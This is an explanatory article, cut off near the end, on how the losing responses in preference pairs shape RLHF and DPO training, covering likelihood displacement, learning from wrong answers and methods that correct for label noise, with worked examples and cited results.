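# What the losing response in a preference pair can teach a model

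## What a preference pair records

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response an annotator preferred. The preferred response is the winning response, usually called "chosen" in research papers, and the other is the losing response, usually called "rejected". Developers train language models on large collections of these pairs to bring the models' answers closer to what people want. A response can lose for different reasons, and a standard pair does not record which one applied.

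A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then trains on examples of good answers. Preference training comes after both and refines how the model responds. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to score responses and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the preference stage as largely about style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". Mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers now have a separate kind of training, in which a program tests whether the answer is right. Preference pairs therefore matter most for questions without checkable answers, where it is also hardest to say why a response lost.

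### How a pair comes about

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers sample two responses to the same prompt from the model, and the responses differ because sampling involves some chance. A person then reads both and picks the one they prefer.

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank responses to prompts, most of which came from its customers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. The developers then split each ranking into every possible pair, which gives six pairs from four responses and 36 from nine. The same response can therefore lose in one pair and win in others. A response ranked second out of nine loses one comparison and wins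 seven.

Some pairs involve no human choice. Lambert describes datasets that pair the highest-rated of several responses with a randomly picked lower-rated one, and others that pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. The annotator can also be another language model. The proportions of human and AI preference data behind the newest models are not public.

Lambert also warns against reading "chosen" as "correct". The chosen response is only better than the other one in the pair. Both may be right or both wrong, and the pair doesn't record which.

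### What the record leaves out

Annotators often supply more information than the pair retains. In many interfaces, they rate how strong their preference is, either on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", or on an eight-point scale with no tie option. According to Lambert, developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary signal before training the reward model. A slight preference and an overwhelming one then produce identical records. Some interfaces also collect written notes, but the standard training formula has no term for annotators' reasons.

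A preference pair usually doesn't record how the votes split either, often because there was only one vote. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons, to save money. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, also usually collected one label per comparison, to get through more of them. On a subset with enough shared comparisons, its researchers tried using the majority label, the most common choice among three annotators, and agreement with their own judgments rose from 72% to 77%. But a majority label doesn't show whether the vote was 2–1 or 3–0.

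The record also omits who chose. The annotator who labels training pairs is often not the user who later talks to the trained model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors followed the researchers' instructions and had to guess what the writer of a prompt had wanted, without seeing where the answer would appear. The customers who supplied the prompts were not representative of all users either.

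How much this matters depends on how far the two groups differ. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four, and used the models to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data, so the preferences carried over fairly well from some contractors to others. But all the contractors had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so the test is weak evidence about users in general.

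### From votes to scores

Suppose someone asks a model how a heat pump works, and it gives a detailed answer, A, and a short answer, B. Of 100 people who compare them, 70 choose A and 30 choose B.

A reward model turns such choices into scores. It is typically a language model with an altered final layer, so that it puts out one number for a prompt and a response. To train it, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It is the assumption that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

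P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

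For each pair, training then tries to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the recorded choice:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss is close to zero when the winner scores far above the loser, and large when the order is wrong.

Suppose the developers keep all 100 votes. Let d be the gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss is −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d), and its slope is σ(d) − 0.7. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so σ(d) = 0.7 and d = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Widening the gap further would reduce the total loss on the 70 votes for A, but it would increase the total loss on the 30 votes for B by more.

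Suppose the dataset keeps only the majority label, "A beats B". The loss is −log σ(d), where d is A's reward minus B's. It keeps falling as d grows, from 0.36 at a gap of 0.85 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.00005 at 10, but never reaches zero. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, make this point about any response that always wins in the data. They add that a handful of votes can look unanimous even when the wider preference is not. If 80% of people prefer one response, three random annotators will all choose it about half the time. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the same fault as a mistaken target, because training on binary labels treats every preference as certain, including marginal ones.

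A majority label pushes the gap wider without limit, but in practice the gap stays finite, because a reward model has to score many other pairs with the same parameters and developers usually go through the data only once to avoid overfitting. Azar and colleagues argue that reward models end up fitting such extreme labels poorly, and that this poor fit is useful.

A majority label also differs from a single vote, although both record one winner per pair. If a dataset contains many prompts like the one about heat pumps, each judged by one randomly chosen annotator, the short answer will win in about 30% of them, and a model that generalizes across similar prompts can still learn the split. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) states that the average of m random votes is an unbiased estimate of the true share p, with variance p(1 − p)/m, so a single vote is very noisy but unbiased. A majority label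 overstates A's share. A majority of three would pick A 78% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.29, and a majority of a large panel would pick A nearly always.

### Skipping the reward model

In RLHF, developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores, subtracting a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. The setting β controls the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift into kinds of text where the scores are unreliable, or keep giving the same few high-scoring answers.

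Rafailov and colleagues showed how to reach the same goal without a separate reward model, by a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). They started from a known result. The best model under the penalized objective gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the score gives β times the logarithm of a ratio, the response's new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

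DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l) / π_ref(l)] )

In this formula, w is the winning response, l is the losing response, π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response given the prompt, and π_ref is the probability under the reference model. The loss falls when the ratio π/π_ref increases more for the winning response than for the losing one.

To see the effect of β in this example, assume that the reference model is equally likely to produce A and B, and that training on all 100 votes reaches its optimum. With β = 1, the trained model produces A and B in the ratio 7 to 3, the same as the vote. With β = 0.1, the ratio is (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, so B almost disappears even though the data include all 30 of its votes. If the data contain only the majority label, the optimum gives B no probability, and Azar and colleagues show that this is true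 for every value of β.

### Shares and nothing more

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the preference information in such data without assuming that scores exist. This information is the conditional preference distribution, which gives the share of comparisons that each response won, for each prompt and each pair of responses. A's share is the number of records in which A beat B divided by the number of records that compare the two, which in the example is 70/(70 + 30) = 0.7.

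They also proved that fitting a Bradley-Terry model brings its predicted shares as close as possible to the observed ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. If some set of scores can reproduce every share, training with enough data finds it. Otherwise, training finds the nearest approximation. In an experiment on synthetic data with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted shares was about 2.8 percentage points where the data followed the Bradley-Terry model and 6.6 points where they did not.

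Stable differences between people are enough to cause such a mismatch. If the example also included a medium-length answer C, and 70% of people always preferred the longer of two answers while 30% always preferred the shorter, every pair would split 70/30. The Bradley-Terry model represents a 70% share as a score gap of 0.85. If A leads C by 0.85 and C leads B by 0.85, the model puts A ahead of B by 1.69, a share of 84%, so no scores fit all three pairs. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores predict 64% for A against C and for C against B, and 76% for A against B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists differences between annotators among the ways real preferences break the model's assumptions.

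Even a perfectly measured share leaves its cause open. As *Judging with Confidence* sets out, the probability of a preference is an average over annotators. If everyone has a fixed choice, 0.7 is the fraction of people who prefer A. But it would also be 0.7 if every single person wavered and chose A seven times in ten, and anonymous votes cannot separate these cases, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026). At least five readings of B's loss are compatible with the vote:

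- B is the worse response. It leaves out something that any reader would need, and the 30 people who chose it overlooked that or did not mind.
- Some labels are mistakes. Annotators hurried, misread an answer or clicked the wrong button, and on reflection they would have chosen differently. This can happen in either direction, so a recorded loss for B may itself be the error.
- People disagree. Seventy want detail, thirty want brevity, and each would make the same choice again tomorrow.
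- Context is missing. The better answer depends on something that the record omits, such as whether the reader is an engineer or is standing in a shop with a phone. The same person might choose A in one situation and B in the other.
- The two are nearly tied. The annotators had little reason to prefer either, but the form required a choice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement of this kind, above all over similar texts, even between annotators who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent.

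## How training uses the losing response

Preference training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. Each preference pair pushes the probability of the winning response up and that of the losing response down. The downward push is the same no matter why the response lost.

### The update from a single pair

A gradient gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each parameter, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Rafailov and colleagues worked out the gradient of the DPO loss. For one pair, training moves the parameters in the direction

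β · σ(s(l) − s(w)) · [∇ log π(w) − ∇ log π(l)], where s(y) = β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here ∇ log π(w) is the direction that raises the log-probability of the winning response fastest, and subtracting ∇ log π(l) lowers the log-probability of the losing one. The factor σ(s(l) − s(w)) is a weight between 0 and 1, where s is the model's implicit score for a response and measures how far the response's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model.

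At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both scores are zero and the weight is 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1. If the loser's log-probability has since risen by 20 more than the winner's, the weight is 0.88. If the winner's has risen by 20 more than the loser's, the weight is 0.12. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly and little to pairs that it already ranks correctly.

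"Wrongly" here describes the scores, which can favour the winner even when the model is likelier to produce the loser. Suppose the reference model gives the winner a log-probability of −100 and the loser −60, and training moves them to −95 and −75. The scores now favour the winner by 2 and the weight has dropped to 0.12, but the model is still about 500 million times likelier to produce the loser. Whether a ranking counts as wrong also depends on the label. If an annotator clicked the wrong button, a model whose scores favour the better response counts as mistaken and the pair gets a large weight. Some losses are modified to limit the effect of mislabelled pairs.

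When training uses a separate reward model, the losing response affects the language model only through the reward model's scores. DPO trains the language model on the losing response itself, which makes that response's effect easier to study.

### When both responses lose probability

The DPO loss depends on the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, and this ratio can grow while both responses become less likely. Suppose the winner's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the loser's from 0.1 to 0.01. The winner goes from four times as likely as the loser to twenty times as likely, and with β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62. The total probability of all other responses grows from 0.5 to 0.79. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, the loss doesn't directly constrain how that probability is spread among them.

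Several research teams had already noticed that winning responses could become less likely during training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and studied its causes. In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. The answer was one token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" became more likely.

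Displacement can also be harmless. When the same Llama model learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability shifted to variants such as lowercase "yes".

A model has a vector for every token, and a token becomes more likely when its vector aligns better with the model's internal state. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Because the words are close in meaning, their vectors have much in common that cancels in the subtraction, and the remainder can point towards words unlike either of them. Razin and colleagues proved that, in this one-token setting, other tokens gain more when their vectors align better with the difference.

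In longer responses, the change in the winner's probability also depends on how similar the model's internal states are for the two texts. Razin and colleagues scored this similarity and trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The winner's probability fell most for the most similar pairs and rose for the least similar. Edit distance, a measure of how many characters or words differ, did not predict the effect.

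High-scoring pairs often had a loser longer than the winner. If that holds for the heat pump example, displacement is more likely in the 30 records where the short answer won than in the 70 where the detailed one did. Training on the minority's votes would then be less reliable at raising the probability of the short answer.

The most serious result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two responses to each request, and used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals over compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so the models were trained to prefer one refusal over another. Refusal rates on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and rates on held-out test requests fell similarly. Training only on the 5% of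 pairs with the least similar responses prevented the drop. Adding a term that rewards imitating the winning response also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

These experiments are now two years old and used models of at most 8 billion parameters, but later work kept finding the effect. *ACPO* (2026) reports it in models that handle images as well as text, where the winner's implicit score rose early in DPO training and then declined. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for DPO and related methods.

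Researchers disagree about the remedy. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the problem to the loss not properly accounting for responses outside the pair, and adds a term that keeps the pair's total probability steady. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) explores alternatives to the penalty that keeps the model near its reference. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs, in which the two responses are close in quality, but moves them to supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates given answers. In the paper's tests, this approach beat two earlier remedies.

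Displacement is not necessarily harmful. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves ordinary instruction-following, which suggests that the displaced probability often goes to acceptable answers.

### How much the loser matters

Three studies from 2025 seem to disagree about the loser's importance. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that the loser dominates the loss. The loss approaches zero as the loser's probability does, even if the winner becomes less likely, provided the winner's probability doesn't also approach zero. The DPO update pushes equally hard on the two log-probabilities, but a given change in probability affects the loss more when the response is less likely. If the winner has probability 0.4 and the loser 0.1, a small change in the loser's probability affects the loss four times as much as the same change in the winner's, and this ratio grows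 as the loser becomes less likely.

Their remedy, Bounded-DPO, replaces the loser's probability in the loss with a mixture:

λ π(l) + (1 − λ) π_ref(l)

With λ = 0.5, the mixture can't fall below half the loser's reference probability. Once the loser's probability is close to zero, the loss can fall much further only if the winner's probability rises. Cho and colleagues proved that, with this λ and a dataset of one pair, the winner keeps at least half its original probability as long as every step reduces the loss.

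IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions, using a program to check the responses. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, Bounded-DPO scored 27.15 and DPO scored 25.25. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 74.28 and 72.73. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so gains of this size are weak evidence. They also saw the probabilities of both the winning and losing responses fall under DPO, but in a deliberately extreme set-up, with 100 passes through 1% of a dataset.

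Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the responses and kept the loss function the same. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and formed pairs of different quality. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers, with a correction for length. On the UltraFeedback dataset, when the best response was always the winner, the score was 36.5 with the worst response as the loser and 33.6 with the second-best. When the worst response was always the loser, the score rose from 25.8 with a low-quality winner to 36.5 with the best.

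A better winning response usually also widens the quality gap between it and the losing response, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Better winners added 7.1 and 8.7 points when the gap stayed about the same. Pairing the same winners with worse losers widened the gap but added only 0.8 and 1.4 points.

Another experiment used a version of DPO in which the winners stay fixed and the current model generates the losers. It scored 37.6, close to the 35.8 from supervised fine-tuning on the winners alone. The scores are close because the gradient of the log-probability, ∇ log π, averages to exactly zero over a model's own samples. When β is small, the weight DPO gives each pair stays close to 0.5, so the updates against the losers nearly cancel and imitation of the winners remains.

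In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found that a model can learn from a pair even when the winning response is no better than what the model already produces. They hypothesize that the difference in quality between the two responses, the delta, can be enough to show a direction for improvement.

The first test used a feature that is easy to count, bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, since the model imitated them. DPO on pairs that preferred an answer with three headings to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model made nearly every word a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged, at 6.1. The losing response showed the model which way to change but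 not how far. In the heat pump example, a preference for A over B could similarly lead to answers much longer than A.

In a realistic test, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet undergone preference training. The winning responses came from a 3-billion-parameter model with similar overall ability to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and the losing responses came from a model half that size. No judge compared individual answers. Training raised the model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models to write and judge answers, gave 63.0.

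Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven model sizes, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Gains grew with the average difference in rating up to about 0.55 and then levelled off. But when the winners came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the losers from one with 32 or 14 billion, training made the 8-billion-parameter model worse and made both responses less likely. The researchers suspect this happened because even the losers were much better than the model's own answers, so training pushed it away from good behaviour.

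The findings are largely compatible. Cho and colleagues describe what reduces the loss, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers. Pan and colleagues found little benefit from making losers worse, as one would expect beyond the plateau that Geng and colleagues found, although the two teams measured gaps on different scales. The loser's role also depends on the winner. Imitating the winner already helps if it is better than the model's own answers; otherwise, the improvement has to come from the contrast with the loser.

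The remaining conflict is over how much the winner's quality matters. Geng and colleagues found that it matters little once it reaches the level of the model in training, while Pan and colleagues found large gains from better winners, even though both started from the same Tülu model. The choice of test may explain part of the difference. Pan and colleagues' large gains were on AlpacaEval 2, and the same improvements in the winners added only 0.7 and 2.8 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

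### Training on wrong answers alone

In mathematics, a model can learn a lot from wrong answers alone. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt 7,500 problems eight times each, while a program checked the answers. Correct attempts received a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. They trained one copy of the model only on correct attempts and another only on wrong ones, and compared them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses both kinds of attempt.

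The table gives the percentage of test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in one attempt and in 256 attempts.

| Training signal | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 |

Training on correct attempts concentrated probability on solutions the model had already found, which made its answers somewhat less varied. Training on wrong attempts lowered the probability of the tokens in them and raised that of the alternatives, especially those that were already likely, so this method depends on what the model has learned beforehand. Its results also got worse after hundreds of steps, so longer training may need some reinforcement of correct answers.

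Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested how far the result depends on a model's prior ability. Qwen2.5-7B, which is strong at mathematics, improved from 40.8 to 68.7 on the MATH500 benchmark after training on wrong attempts alone, close to the 71.0 it reached with both correct and wrong attempts. On a set of logic puzzles, training on wrong attempts alone left its score at 1.5, while correct attempts alone raised it to 24.8 and both kinds raised it to 42.6. If nearly all the alternatives are wrong too, making one wrong answer less likely mostly makes other wrong answers more likely.

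The boundary isn't sharp, however. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Wu and colleagues class as weak at mathematics, still gained 4.4 points on MATH500 from training on wrong attempts alone, compared with 6.1 from training on both correct and wrong attempts.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* that plausible wrong answers are the most useful. They trained one copy of a model on correct answers to science questions and another on wrong answers, then chose the option with the highest probability under the first copy relative to the second. Accuracy was 81%, versus 66% for the first copy alone. Wrong options from the same question worked better than answers to other questions. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the wrong answers activate knowledge the model already has, since a few hundred of them can't teach it much science.

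When a single model learns from both correct and wrong answers, penalizing a wrong answer that is nearly right can hold back the correct ones. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers and rewards each one relative to the group average. They found a form of likelihood displacement in which some correct answers barely gained probability or lost it, especially when the wrong answers in the group were nearly right or had the right result in the wrong format. Those wrong answers shared good reasoning steps with the correct ones, and the penalty applied to every token, including the ones in those steps. Leaving out wrong answers lowered average performance by 1.3%, so Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on the tokens responsible for the displacement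 and got better results.

### "Wrong" and "less preferred"

A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is wrong regardless of the other answers, and a program can check it. Zhu and colleagues rely on this to separate the effects of positive and negative rewards. They point out that a reward model's scores lack a fixed sign, because training often subtracts the average score of a batch. The same response can then earn a positive reward among weak responses and a negative one among strong responses.

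Whether a response is the loser in a preference pair likewise depends on the response it is paired with. Even if a program verified every sentence in the short answer B, B would still be the loser in 70 records.

When training makes a losing response less likely, other responses become more likely. In mathematics, a program can test whether those responses are correct. If training makes B less likely, the probability may shift to a better short answer, a longer one, or something that neither group wanted, and the pair contains no test to distinguish them.

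Standard training therefore takes only a direction, away from the losing response, and a weight. The weight depends on how the model currently scores the two responses, not on why B lost. DPO applies the same update whether B left out an essential fact or is a response that suits people who want brevity. The model should add the missing fact in the first case, but in the second it should still give B to the people it suits. Training on losing responses paired with personas is one attempt to do this.

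## Label noise and the methods that correct for it

Some responses are recorded as losing because of label noise, meaning that the annotator would have chosen differently on careful reflection. Training on such a pair pushes the model in the wrong direction. Researchers have proposed many methods to reduce this effect, and most of them make the same assumption about how wrong labels arise.

### The flip model

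Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, set out the usual model in two steps. There is first a true preference between two responses. With probability ε, called the flip rate, the record then shows the reverse:

P(recorded winner = true loser) = ε, where 0 < ε < 1/2

The flip rate is the same for every pair, whatever the responses contain. It must be below one half, because otherwise most labels would be wrong and the data would favor the worse responses.

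In the strictest version, every pair has one true winner. If A is the true winner in the heat pump example, all 100 people should have chosen it, so a 70/30 split means that ε is 0.3 and that each of the 30 votes for B is a slip. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues use a looser version, in which true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and can be split before any noise occurs. If A's true share is p, its share in the records is

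q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Flips therefore move every share towards one half. With ε = 0.2, a true share of 83% appears in the records as 70%.

Even the looser version allows only one correct ranking. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that one response has a higher true reward than another exactly when it wins more than half of their comparisons. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) likewise takes the clean label to be the one with a true probability above one half. Under these definitions, the majority is right about every pair, so two groups that prefer different responses can't both be right.

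### Smoothing and debiasing

Let L(w, l) be the DPO loss for a record as written, and L(l, w) the loss for the same record with the winner and loser swapped. Label smoothing trains on both, with a small weight on the swapped version:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) L(w, l) + ε L(l, w)

This method is also known as conservative DPO. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that it leaves a bias, and propose a debiased loss that they call robust DPO:

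debiased loss = [(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

The main change in the debiased loss is the minus sign, which subtracts a weighted DPO loss computed with the two responses swapped. Averaged over the possible flips, the debiased loss provably equals the DPO loss on the clean labels.

The minus sign also makes the two methods move the weight in the heat pump example in opposite directions. With ε = 0.2, smoothing gives "A beats B" a total weight of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, while debiasing gives it (0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.83. The last column of the table shows how much more likely A becomes than B if training reaches its optimum with β = 0.1 and the reference model produces both equally often.

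| Loss | Target share, A/B | Score gap | A to B in the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 70/30 | 0.85 | 4,800 to 1 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.2 | 62/38 | 0.49 | 134 to 1 |
| Debiased, ε = 0.2 | 83/17 | 1.61 | 9.8 million to 1 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.3 | 58/42 | 0.32 | 25 to 1 |
| Debiased, ε = 0.3 | 100/0 | no limit | B disappears |

Smoothing moves the target further towards a tie, which protects against overconfidence but doesn't undo the flips. It helps most when a dataset keeps only the majority label. Ordinary DPO would then widen the gap between A and B without limit, whereas smoothing with ε = 0.2 stops at 80/20.

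Debiasing tries to undo the flips, and its result depends heavily on ε. At ε = 0.3, the 30 votes for B add 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to the weight on "B beats A", and the 70 votes for A subtract 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. These cancel, so training proceeds as if all 100 votes had gone to A. Above 0.3, the weight on "B beats A" becomes negative, and the loss for this pair can fall without limit as the gap grows.

The votes alone aren't enough to determine ε. A 70/30 split fits a true share of 70% with no noise, 83% with a flip rate of 0.2, or 100% with a flip rate of 0.3. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treat ε as known in their proofs, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. This is a reasonable way to choose a setting, but it doesn't measure how many labels are wrong.

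They also proved a bound on how far the trained model can be from the best one. A flip rate of ε multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.7 at a rate of 0.2 and 5 at 0.4. Since the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, training with a flip rate of 0.4 takes 25 times as much data as training with clean labels to reach the same bound. In their experiments on film reviews and on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, robust DPO withstood noisy labels better than ordinary or smoothed DPO.

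Nishimori and colleagues avoid the need to know ε by using a symmetric loss ℓ, for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals a constant K. Flipping a share ε of the labels changes the average loss from ℓ(z) to (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK, which has its minimum in the same place. In the heat pump example, where d is the score gap, the average loss 0.7ℓ(d) + 0.3ℓ(−d) simplifies to 0.4ℓ(d) + 0.3K. The method resists noise because it ignores the size of the majority, so the best d is the same here as for a unanimous vote or a vote of 51 to 49.

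### Estimating the flip rate pair by pair

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates for each pair the probability that its label is reversed. The paper's method, FA-DPO, predicts this probability from the lengths of the responses, how improbable the text is under the model, and the model's implicit scores. Training alternates between improving these predictions and improving the language model.

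The loss is −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label and ε is the estimated flip rate, now specific to the pair. When p is 0.1, ordinary DPO applies a weight of 0.9 to the update, but an estimated flip rate of 0.2 reduces the weight to 0.21. At an estimated rate of 0.5 the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 the update reverses and the model learns to prefer the response recorded as the loser.

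Xu and colleagues showed that the method works as if the labels were clean if the estimated flip rates are accurate. Those rates are difficult to estimate from features of the responses. Long or hard-to-read responses may cause more labeling mistakes, but people also have preferences about length. In the heat pump example, length is what the two groups disagree on.

ROPO, a method from Liang and colleagues, limits, without estimating flip rates, the large weights that DPO gives to records that contradict the model. Under ROPO, a record's weight rises at first as the contradiction grows, then falls. ROPO also periodically drops the records with the highest losses and samples new responses to their prompts so that the prompts can still be used.

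Dropping records works only with the damped weight, because the DPO loss is poor at separating clean records from flipped ones. In Liang and colleagues' example of two pairs with true shares of 60% and a flip rate of 30%, the model's predicted shares must be within 4 percentage points of their final values before the DPO loss reliably ranks a clean record below a flipped one. With ROPO, reversing 40% of the labels lowered the win rate (the share of comparisons a judge decides in a model's favour) by at most 4%.

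*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), where PLC stands for posterior label correction, adds the possibility that neither response is better. For each record, the method measures how far the model's scores favour the recorded winner, compared with the recent average over other records. A high value is evidence that the label is clean, a low value that it is flipped, and a value near the average that the pair is a tie. The method converts this evidence into three weights that add up to one and uses them to mix three losses: the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss with the responses swapped, and a penalty on any large score gap. Training begins with ordinary DPO alone because the scores carry little information at first.

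Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with ordinary DPO in 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, with a reward model as the judge. PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons on average, and the next-best method won 55.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO won 56.8% on one benchmark and 61.3% on another. The gains varied greatly with the training data. PLC-DPO averaged 74.3% on a dataset derived from HH-RLHF and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, but only 50.6% and 50.2% on two comparatively clean datasets. When the researchers reversed 30% of the labels in those two, it won about 70%. ROPO nearly matched PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback, at 59.6%, but fell to 39.0% and 34.6% on two other datasets, so its resistance to artificial noise did not extend to every dataset.

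The method can also help find reversed labels. After Cho and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels in a dataset, the average flip weight was 0.47 for those records and 0.20 for the rest. A reversed record had a higher flip weight than an unreversed one about 73% of the time.

But a low score gap shows only that a label contradicts what the model has learned so far. If the detailed answer wins for most prompts like the one about heat pumps, a record in which the short answer won will tend to get a high flip weight. Some of the training on that record then favours the detailed answer, which the annotator rejected.

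Cho and colleagues studied this question partly with MultiPref, a dataset in which several annotators judged each pair. The average tie weight was 0.081 for the 4,413 pairs on which annotators were unanimous, 0.090 for the 4,774 on which they diverged, and 0.100 for the 1,274 that most of them called a tie. With so many pairs, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. Disagreement raised the tie weight by less than one percentage point. Even a high tie weight would only discourage the model from favouring either response, without teaching it that some people prefer one and some the other.

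If a dataset identifies its annotators, another option is to estimate each annotator's reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does this and uses the estimates to infer a true label for each pair. This makes sense for finding careless annotators. But if reliability means agreement with the inferred label, an annotator who consistently prefers short answers can look unreliable in a group that mostly prefers long ones.

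### Leaving suspect records out

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train reward models on individually rated responses rather than pairs. Optimal transport is the mathematics of matching one collection to another with the smallest total mismatch. Here, it matches rated responses with the model's predictions, and the mismatch is large if the texts differ in meaning or the rating differs from the prediction.

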